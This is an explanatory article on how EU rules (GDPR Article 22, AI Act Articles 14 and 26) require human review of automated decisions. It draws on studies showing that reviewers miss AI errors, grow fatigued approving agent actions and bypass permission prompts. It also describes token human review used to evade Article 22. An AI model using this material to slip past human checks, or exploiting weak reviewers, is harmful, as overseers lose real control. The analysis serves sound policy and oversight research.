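# What happens to AI compliance rules when the human review they require becomes impossible

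## What the rules ask of a human reviewer

Several laws and standards on automated decisions include human review as a safeguard. A person checks, or at least has the power to check, what a computer system has decided about someone, and can change the outcome. In the European Union, the main versions of this safeguard are in two laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the makers of certain systems to build them so that people can oversee them. Some organisations also adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

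All of this depends on someone having the time and understanding to check. Many systems now make decisions that are too frequent, too fast or too complex for anyone to examine each one. What happens to a rule then depends on what it required, and none of these texts requires a human to review every AI decision.

Case-by-case review means that a person examines an individual decision and can change it before it takes effect. Review on request means that a person re-examines a decision that has already taken effect, because the affected person asked. Human oversight, the AI Act's own term, is broader. It means that people can understand, monitor, override and stop a system, which they may be able to do without examining every decision it makes.

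As volume rises, case-by-case review becomes impractical long before the other kinds do, because it takes far more staff time. A hypothetical lender scores 50,000 loan applications a month. If a loan officer spends ten minutes on each one before the answer goes out, case-by-case review takes more than 8,300 hours, the full working month of about 52 people. If the system answers by itself and one applicant in a hundred asks for a second look, review on request takes about 83 hours. Oversight might need only a few analysts who watch the refusal rates and can switch the system off.

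### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) governs what organisations may do with personal data. The organisation in charge of the data is the "controller", and the person the data is about is the "data subject". Article 22(1) gives data subjects the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

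Both halves of that sentence limit the rule. A decision has legal effects if, for instance, it cancels a contract, denies a social benefit or refuses someone entry to a country. The standard examples of a similarly significant effect are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human involved. An advertisement for a fashion shop will usually fall below the threshold, even if the choice to show it is fully automated. If a person takes a real part in the decision, Article 22(1) does not apply, however serious the effects.

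Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right of the data subject. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) set out both readings in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* and argued that the choice has far-reaching consequences for everyone involved. If Article 22 is only a right that people must invoke, a company can automate every decision and provide a human reviewer only for those who object. If it is a prohibition, the company needs a human in the decision, or a legal exception, before the first case arrives. The EU's data protection authorities treat it as a prohibition in their joint guidelines, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that such processing is lawful only within the exceptions.

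A controller may let a machine decide alone under three exceptions: when the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract exception, the law can permit automated decisions without human review because that review is impossible. In their guidelines, the data protection authorities accept that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical or impossible. Their example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot find suitable candidates without first sifting out the irrelevant ones by machine. Automated decisions may then be "necessary". But the authorities read necessity narrowly. A controller has to show that no other effective and less intrusive method is available, and wanting to save money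 or time is not enough.

Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on the exception for contract or consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must set out suitable safeguards. Human intervention under Article 22(3) is review on request, so the work grows with the number of people who complain rather than the number of decisions. According to the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the result and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person has supplied. Each review is demanding, but there may be few of them.

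Article 22(4) sets stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. Even when an exception allows solely automated decisions, a controller may not base one on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

A controller can put a person into the process to stay outside Article 22, but the authorities warn that it cannot escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies whatever the system produces and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Under the guidelines, the involvement must be meaningful, which means it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts and regulators have repeatedly had to consider how much influence is enough.

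A controller can therefore comply with Article 22 without case-by-case review if an exception applies. If none applies and the decision is serious, the controller has to involve a person meaningfully in each decision or stop making such decisions by machine, so high volume causes the most difficulty in this case.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems more than decisions. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for hiring and credit scoring, and it divides those duties between providers and deployers. According to the definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A software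 company that sells a hiring tool is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer.

Article 14(1), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies) can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably have foreseen.

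Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it doesn't quantify how much oversight is enough. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Recital 73, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, gives examples of what could be built in. As reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, these include operational constraints that the system cannot override by itself, and responsiveness to the human operator. Such a constraint applies to every decision without a person reviewing any of them.

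Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it, and to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, above all where the system advises a person who then decides;
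- interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

The list describes abilities and doesn't oblige anyone to use them on each output. A lender is not in breach merely because a supervisor who could reverse any of 50,000 credit decisions opens only forty of them. This is where human oversight differs most clearly from case-by-case review. The test under Article 22 is whether a person took part in the decision about a particular applicant, while the test under Article 14 is whether people have adequate control over the system that produces such decisions.

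There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on that difference. First, for some systems, having a person approve every output may be the only measure commensurate with the risk, so Article 14 can lead to case-by-case review even though its wording does not require it. Second, the power to override an output "in any particular situation" is worth little if the output takes effect before anyone can see it. A provider can supply the button and the training and still leave the overseer unable to do anything except stop the whole system. Article 14 does not settle whether that still counts as effective oversight, which depends on how "commensurate" and "proportionate" are interpreted.

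Article 14 does require case-by-case review in one place. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises someone at a distance, for instance by comparing a face on camera with a large database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

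The two-person check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces and border authorities are the obvious users of such systems, so the strictest human check in the Act may apply to relatively few of them, depending on what national legislators decide.

### What Article 26 adds for the deployer

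Even when a provider designs a system for oversight, the deployer employs the people who carry it out. Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no ratio of people to decisions and doesn't mention time, though one could argue that a reviewer with eight seconds per case lacks the necessary support. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

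The article's other duties concern the system as a whole. Deployers must monitor its operation on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which gives a later reviewer some record to work from. For banks and other financial institutions, complying with the internal-governance rules of financial services law counts as meeting the monitoring duty.

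Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 26 requires this notice but gives no right of review, so someone rejected by software would have to use Article 22 to reach a human.

For police work, Article 26(10) partly fills the gap left by the exemption in Article 14(5). It covers "post-remote" identification, where investigators search material recorded earlier. A court, or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, must authorise the use of such a system in a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, either beforehand or within 48 hours. No authorisation is needed when police are making a first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts tied to the offence. As in Article 22 of the GDPR, the word "solely" limits the rule on decisions: law enforcement authorities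 may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. An officer must therefore contribute something to the decision, even where national law has waived the check by a second person.

Complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other. The supermarket chain from earlier could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act by appointing trained overseers, monitoring its hiring tool daily and keeping a working stop button. But if the tool still sends out rejections that nobody has looked at, each one is a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the chain needs an exception. Conversely, a recruiter who weighs every application properly takes the decisions out of Article 22, but the system may still lack the controls that Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

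### When the AI Act's duties begin

Article 22 has applied since 2018. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

The rules for Annex III uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, Parliament and Council postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They said the technical standards were behind schedule, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, so oversight means the same as before, but organisations have more time to work out how to provide it.

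Under the amended Article 111(2), as published on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A single unit is enough to qualify, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 14, the oversight rule, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private deployers have no final deadline. A sizeable share of the systems that now decide too fast for anyone to check could stay outside the oversight rule as long as nobody significantly redesigns them.

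The requirements for products may change again. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit how particular requirements apply, including Article 14. Under the Omnibus, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, and equivalent requirements are due under the machinery rules by August 2028.

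None of this changes the GDPR, which the AI Act expressly leaves unaffected. Until December 2027, then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main source of the human review requirement, and it may change too. The law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the Commission's wider package of November 2025 also contained amendments to the GDPR, which Parliament and Council were still negotiating after the AI part had become law.

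### A standard for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and internal checks an organisation uses to manage its AI work. A certificate shows that the organisation has such a system. It does not show that any particular AI decision was sound or that a person reviewed it.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Engineers and compliance staff seldom cite article numbers. They talk about a "human in the loop", often without agreeing on what that involves, and Article 14 does not use the phrase. A guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is one of the more careful attempts to connect their vocabulary to the law's. The guide, revised on 10 December 2025, is not legally binding. It grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies tried out compliance with the Act, and it serves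 as interim guidance until European standards arrive, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in preparation.

The guide treats the loop terms as levels of autonomy that somebody has to choose when designing a system:

- Human-in-the-loop means that a person intervenes in every action before it takes effect. The system proposes and the person validates or adjusts, so the action is only partly automated. This is case-by-case review.
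- Human-on-the-loop means that the system acts by itself and a person supervises afterwards, with the possibility of reversing what it did. Review on request is one form of this, but staff may also go looking for errors that nobody has complained about.
- Human-in-command means that a human being bears ultimate responsibility for the system and makes the critical decisions about its operation. In the agency's view this must always be present, whichever of the other levels applies.

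The deployer chooses the level of human oversight to suit its use, and the provider must build the mechanisms that make that level possible. Whatever the level, someone must be able to deactivate the system immediately. The system should also record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally chose. These records would show how often people changed what the system proposed or did.

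AESIA's position on volume is hard to carry out. It concedes that human intervention in every action is in many cases "not possible given the high volume of actions", and elsewhere in the guide adds "or desirable" to "not possible". Yet for high-risk systems, the only ones Article 14 covers, it usually recommends human-in-the-loop "even if the volume of actions is high". It does not particularly recommend human-on-the-loop for these uses, because a decision that has already taken effect may do damage to someone's fundamental rights that is difficult to reverse.

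That reason is a good one, because a family that waits four months for a wrongly refused benefit does not get those months back when an official corrects the file. But the recommendation and the concession cannot both hold for the same system. If a high-risk system produces more decisions than people can check, and people must check each one, the deployer has to hire more reviewers, slow the system down or give it less to decide. The guide does not draw that conclusion, and neither of its two worked examples involves more cases than the reviewers could handle. In one, a doctor validates or adjusts each insulin dose before the patient loads the pump. In the other, an official reviews families' applications for aid one by one and confirms the amounts the system proposed, in a process that the guide says does not need to be immediate.

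The agency also reads more into Article 14 than the text contains. The Act requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, while the guide has them evaluate the output and make the final decision themselves. It also proposes a mode that generates deliberate errors to test them. This is good-practice advice, but the agency's views will carry weight in Spain, and a company that ignored it would be taking a risk. A deployer elsewhere could still argue, with support from the text of Article 14(3), that strong automatic limits and close monitoring are commensurate with the risks of its system. The guide also gives that argument some support, because it calls for more demanding verification and governance when a person can exercise less oversight over a system. On that principle, an organisation could make up for missing review with other controls, at least in part.

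### The rules side by side

If the required human is missing, the decision itself can be unlawful under the GDPR, while the consequences under the AI Act are mostly penalties set by the member states. The Act's amended Article 99(1), as it appears on EUR-Lex, requires these penalties to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and they may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. In setting them, member states must take account of Commission guidelines, which are to cover Articles 14 and 26 among others.

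| Rule | Who must act | Is case-by-case review required? | What follows if the human part is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1) | Controller | In effect yes, for serious decisions that no exception covers | The decision is solely automated and unlawful |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Controller that relies on contract or consent | No. Review on request | The controller has withheld a mandatory safeguard and breaches Article 22 |
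| AI Act Article 14(1) to (4) | Provider, through design and through measures for the deployer to carry out | Not by its wording, though high risk may make it the commensurate measure | Penalties under national law, once the article applies |
| AI Act Article 14(5) | Deployer of remote biometric identification | Yes, by two people separately, unless the exemption applies | The deployer may not act on the match |
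| AI Act Article 26 | Deployer | No. Competent overseers and monitoring. Police may not base an adverse decision solely on a post-remote biometric match | Penalties under national law, once the article applies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation that chooses to be certified | No | No legal penalty under the standard. The certificate may be at stake if the organisation does not follow its own system |

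## Why review fails: volume, speed and understanding

Case-by-case review can become impossible for three reasons. There may be more decisions than the staff can read. A decision may take effect before anyone has had time to read it. Or a reviewer may have the file and enough time to read it but still be unable to tell whether the system got it right. Hiring more reviewers solves the first problem but not the second, and it only sometimes helps with the third.

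### Too many decisions

Suppose a lender makes 40,000 credit decisions a day and a proper review takes six minutes, which is enough time to open the file, compare the stated income with the documents and read the system's reasons. A reviewer who works seven hours a day can handle 70 cases, so reviewing every decision would take about 571 people, assuming no absences.

If the lender has 20 reviewers and they look at every decision, they can spend 12.6 seconds on each case. If they take the full six minutes, they can review only 1,400 cases a day, or 3.5% of the total, and the other 38,600 decisions go out unread. A lender that has promised a human check on every decision will be tempted to choose the 12.6-second review, because it can then still claim that somebody looked.

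Hiring more reviewers can fix this problem. Some 550 extra salaries might wipe out the profit on the loans, but full review would still be possible, and the EU's data protection authorities do not accept cost alone as a reason to let a machine decide by itself.

The lender could also spend the money on a system that needs less checking, though it may not be able to identify one from headline accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. The lender would need 224 reviewers for the first system or 169 for the second.

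### Too little time

Hiring more reviewers does not shorten each review. If a file takes six minutes to check, the applicant waits at least six minutes, whether the lender employs 20 reviewers or 5,000. A lender that promises an on-screen answer within three seconds therefore cannot have a person review each case before answering.

That deadline is a commercial choice, and the lender could drop it. It could send approvals at once and hold refusals until someone has read them. The lender would then lose some impatient customers as well as having to pay reviewers, but it could choose to bear those costs.

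Other deadlines are set by the task itself. A fraud filter has to accept or block a card payment while the customer stands at the till, and a six-minute review would take too long however much was spent on reviewers. People can set the filter's rules beforehand or correct its mistakes afterwards. Correction works for a blocked payment, which the customer can try again, but much less well for money that has already gone to a thief.

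### Outputs the reviewer cannot evaluate

To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs a way to reach an answer without relying on the machine's. If the system has read an income of €2,400 as €24,000, a loan officer can catch the error by checking the payslip. But a payslip can't confirm that an applicant has a 7% chance of defaulting. The lender finds out years later, if at all, whether it made the right decision. An applicant it refused never gets the chance to repay, so its records may not show that the refusal was wrong.

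*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that the harder it is to corroborate an AI's output independently, the more likely people are to defer to it. It also reports that explanations from the system do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

Spending more helps here if someone could judge the output. A hospital can hire a more experienced radiologist or pay for more evidence, such as a second scan, and a software firm can hire a better programmer. But if nobody can tell whether an individual prediction is good, offering a higher salary won't attract a reviewer who can.

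### How many errors survive

A simple formula shows what review achieves when someone looks at every case:

**Errors that survive = N × e × (1 − d)**

N is the number of decisions, e is the error rate, and d is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. With 40,000 decisions a day and an error rate of 2%, the lender's system makes 800 errors a day. If reviewers catch 90% of them, 80 go uncaught, compared with 640 if they catch only 20%. The lender could employ the same 571 people and follow the same written procedure in both cases.

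Reviewing a small share of cases thoroughly does little by itself to reduce the total number of errors. If the 20 reviewers pick their 1,400 cases at random and catch 90% of the errors in them, they find about 25 errors a day, and about 775 remain. Growth in volume can also increase the total even when the error rate falls. A lender that halves its error rate while tripling its volume has 1,200 errors a day before review, up from 800.

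The formula counts only the errors that reviewers miss, but reviewers also add errors by changing correct decisions. The lender's system gets 39,200 decisions right each day. If reviewers wrongly change one in a hundred of those, they add 392 errors. That is tolerable at a detection rate of 0.9, when they remove 720 errors. At a rate of 0.2 they remove only 160, and the lender would have fewer errors without review.

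The lender also cannot assume that the detection rate will hold steady as the system improves. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people searching for targets missed a larger share of them when targets were rare. In one experiment, they missed more than half when 10% of the items were targets, and the lender's error rate is only 2%. If the lender cut that rate to 1% and its reviewers' detection rate fell from 0.6 to 0.2 as a result, 320 errors a day would still get through review, the same number as before.

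In the same experiments, combining several people's answers reduced misses in most conditions but increased them when targets were rarest. When each reviewer is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it.

The lender might offer reviewers bonuses to check more carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows mathematically why this gets harder as AI gets better. Its model has the same structure as the formula above, with a detection rate that rises with the reviewer's effort. The employer cannot see that effort, so it pays for correct results. But a reviewer who accepts everything the lender's system produces is already right 98% of the time, so effort matters only in the other 2% of cases.

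Yin and colleagues proved that if reviewers receive a fixed sum for each correct decision, the expected payment per case must be at least C/e to keep them working at a given level, where e is the error rate and C is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, that minimum becomes ten times as high. Under more elaborate schemes that reward only accuracy, the required payment still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

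In the model, the employer can avoid this problem by planting known errors among the cases and paying a bonus for catching them. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, even if the AI rarely fails. The proof assumes rational reviewers who know the error rate and weigh pay against effort. A salaried loan officer may stay alert out of professional pride or fear of being sued by a customer, so the result is best read as a warning about accuracy bonuses.

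### How often reviewers catch errors

Everything in the lender's case depends on d, and researchers have measured it, or something close to it, in several professions. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Just six physicians, or one in eight, mentioned the decline unprompted. When the researchers put the question to them directly, the share who reported it rose to 37.5%.

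The final stage gives a rough detection rate. If every suggestion was wrong, as a reliability of 0% implies, the physicians rejected somewhat more than half of the errors. At a detection rate of 0.58, the lender would miss 336 errors a day.

One group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is often proposed to reduce automation bias. It did not help, and in the final stage this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

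As Neely notes, this was a laboratory task that tested a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. The abruptness arguably makes the result more worrying, because a system that goes from mostly right to always wrong ought to be easier to catch than one that makes a mistake in one case in fifty.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience therefore reduced the effect, but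 even very experienced readers rated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions incorrectly.

AI errors can still mislead people who have been trained to use AI. NEJM Clinician reported on a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the answers one group received, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much worse they might have done without it.

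The design of the review screen also affects whether people correct the AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Many review screens let staff approve with one click but require a written reason for a refusal. A lender could change this design cheaply.

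Some groups resist bad advice much better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice that contradicted it and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These rates are far lower than the radiologists' results would suggest, but they count only people who gave up an answer of their own, and a reviewer with 12.6 seconds per case may never form one.

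Reviewers can also fail to correct an AI system even when they often ignore its advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

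The professionals followed the fair system and the generic one equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair system did not, and those advised by the generic system discriminated against women. But even when the system rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more in the experiment by following the advice.

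Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnosed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than the automation bias one might have expected. The override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, doesn't show whether the reviewer overrode the right ones, so a bank might mistake this many rejected recommendations for careful review. In later interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override and complained that they got no feedback on how their decisions turned out.

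A lender short of staff might send its reviewers only the cases in which the system is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows that reviewers may still fail to correct the system's errors. The researchers gave people 122 test questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so the selection did find cases that needed review. But seeing the model's top two answers improved people's accuracy only on the questions the model had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

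AI assistance did improve human review in one legal setting. A court gives a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, which is common in debt cases. Someone has to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant that supplied citations raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by more than 25%. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors when checking the debt's balance at the time the original lender wrote it off.

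The people in that study were checking creditors' claims, so it gives no detection rate for AI decisions. It does suggest that review is more workable when each requirement is a narrow question and a citation shows the reviewer where to look for the answer. If the lender's staff saved as much time, a review would take four and a half minutes and the lender would need 429 people instead of 571. Citations would help with income and address checks, but no document can confirm a prediction that a borrower will default.

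### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through a series of its own actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A reviewer checking its work case by case would have to follow every step.

Many agents still take few enough steps for a person to review them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems in 26 fields and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Coding agents can go on much longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, but its longest 0.1% of runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

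Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests would take an hour and forty minutes a day, usually in the middle of other work.

Users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. They rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they were evidently willing to say no sometimes. Plans arrive less often and are easier to form an opinion about, though users may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

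To find out whether people noticed danger, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for what looked like a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the lender's reviewers caught 13.6% of its 800 daily errors, they would miss 691.

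The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the figures when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission requests. Still, the drop over a session is consistent with what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

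Many users had already stopped approving each step. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. In the February figures, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have used the automated check by default.

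Anthropic argues that experienced users haven't given up oversight. They interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence that someone caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). On the company's public programming interface, where customers build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

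People who do look at the finished work can still be confidently wrong about it, so a manager learns very little by asking them whether they are sure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

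Skill made a difference, although the groups were small. The six beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so one can't conclude that five more minutes would have helped participants catch the defects they missed.

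A visible failure made people more attentive only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they give reason to doubt that an occasional scare will keep an overseer alert through a long run of good work.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the AI Act was written for systems other than AI agents. Article 14(4) lists what an overseer must be able to do, and in their view it assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse what it does. Agents may act faster than anyone can read, alongside other agents, and for reasons that people understand poorly. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody foresaw the events that should trigger it. Reversal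 requires a safe earlier state, which cannot be restored once an agent has leaked a customer file.

They add that close oversight is costly and can defeat the purpose of using an agent, which is to have it work alone. A company could slow its agent to the pace of a human reader, but the agent might then not be worth its price.

Article 14(4) doesn't require anyone to watch each action as it happens, so it is more flexible than this criticism suggests. For an agent that drafts documents in a closed folder, a readable log and a working stop control might be enough. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, many agents are not necessarily high-risk systems, so the article may not cover them.

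Their argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But its own model made that estimate by judging actions individually, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where earlier versions are usually easy to restore. Even at 0.8%, an agent that takes 500 actions would take four irreversible ones on average. Something would have to pick those four out of the 500 and show them to a person before the agent took them.

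## When a human step takes a decision outside the law

A reviewer who catches few errors can still change which law applies. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so adding a person can free an organisation from the article's duties. Other laws use different wording, which largely determines whether a minimal human step is worth adding for the organisation.

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for one job. Its software ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 20, invites five people to interview and rejects the other 15. The remaining 480 get an automatic rejection without anyone at the company reading their applications.

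If those 480 rejections are solely automated decisions, the employer needs an exception and in most cases must offer review on request. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR also require it to tell applicants that the decisions are automated and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. If a person took a real part in each rejection, these duties do not apply, although the rest of data protection law still does.

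Reading the other 480 applications at ten minutes each would take the recruiter 80 hours. Scrolling down the list and confirming each rejection in five seconds would take 40 minutes. The EU's data protection authorities would not accept the faster method as meaningful involvement, but they would have to know it was being used. Applicants see only the rejection email, which is the same in both cases. Until somebody investigates, the employer gets the same legal benefit from either method.

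An employer that spends the 80 hours to stay outside Article 22 has done nothing wrong, because its applicants get the human judgment the article is meant to protect. But a rule that applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing also favours an employer with an inattentive recruiter over one that automates openly, tests its software carefully and accepts the extra duties. The barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word "solely" has long been a concern.

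### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

Two organisations can also avoid the rule by dividing the work. One calculates a score and maintains that it decides nothing, while the other makes the decision and can point to an employee who made it. The Court of Justice of the European Union made the rule harder to avoid this way in credit scoring with *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the company involved.

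SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how creditworthy consumers are. Its score is the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as that group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative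 court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

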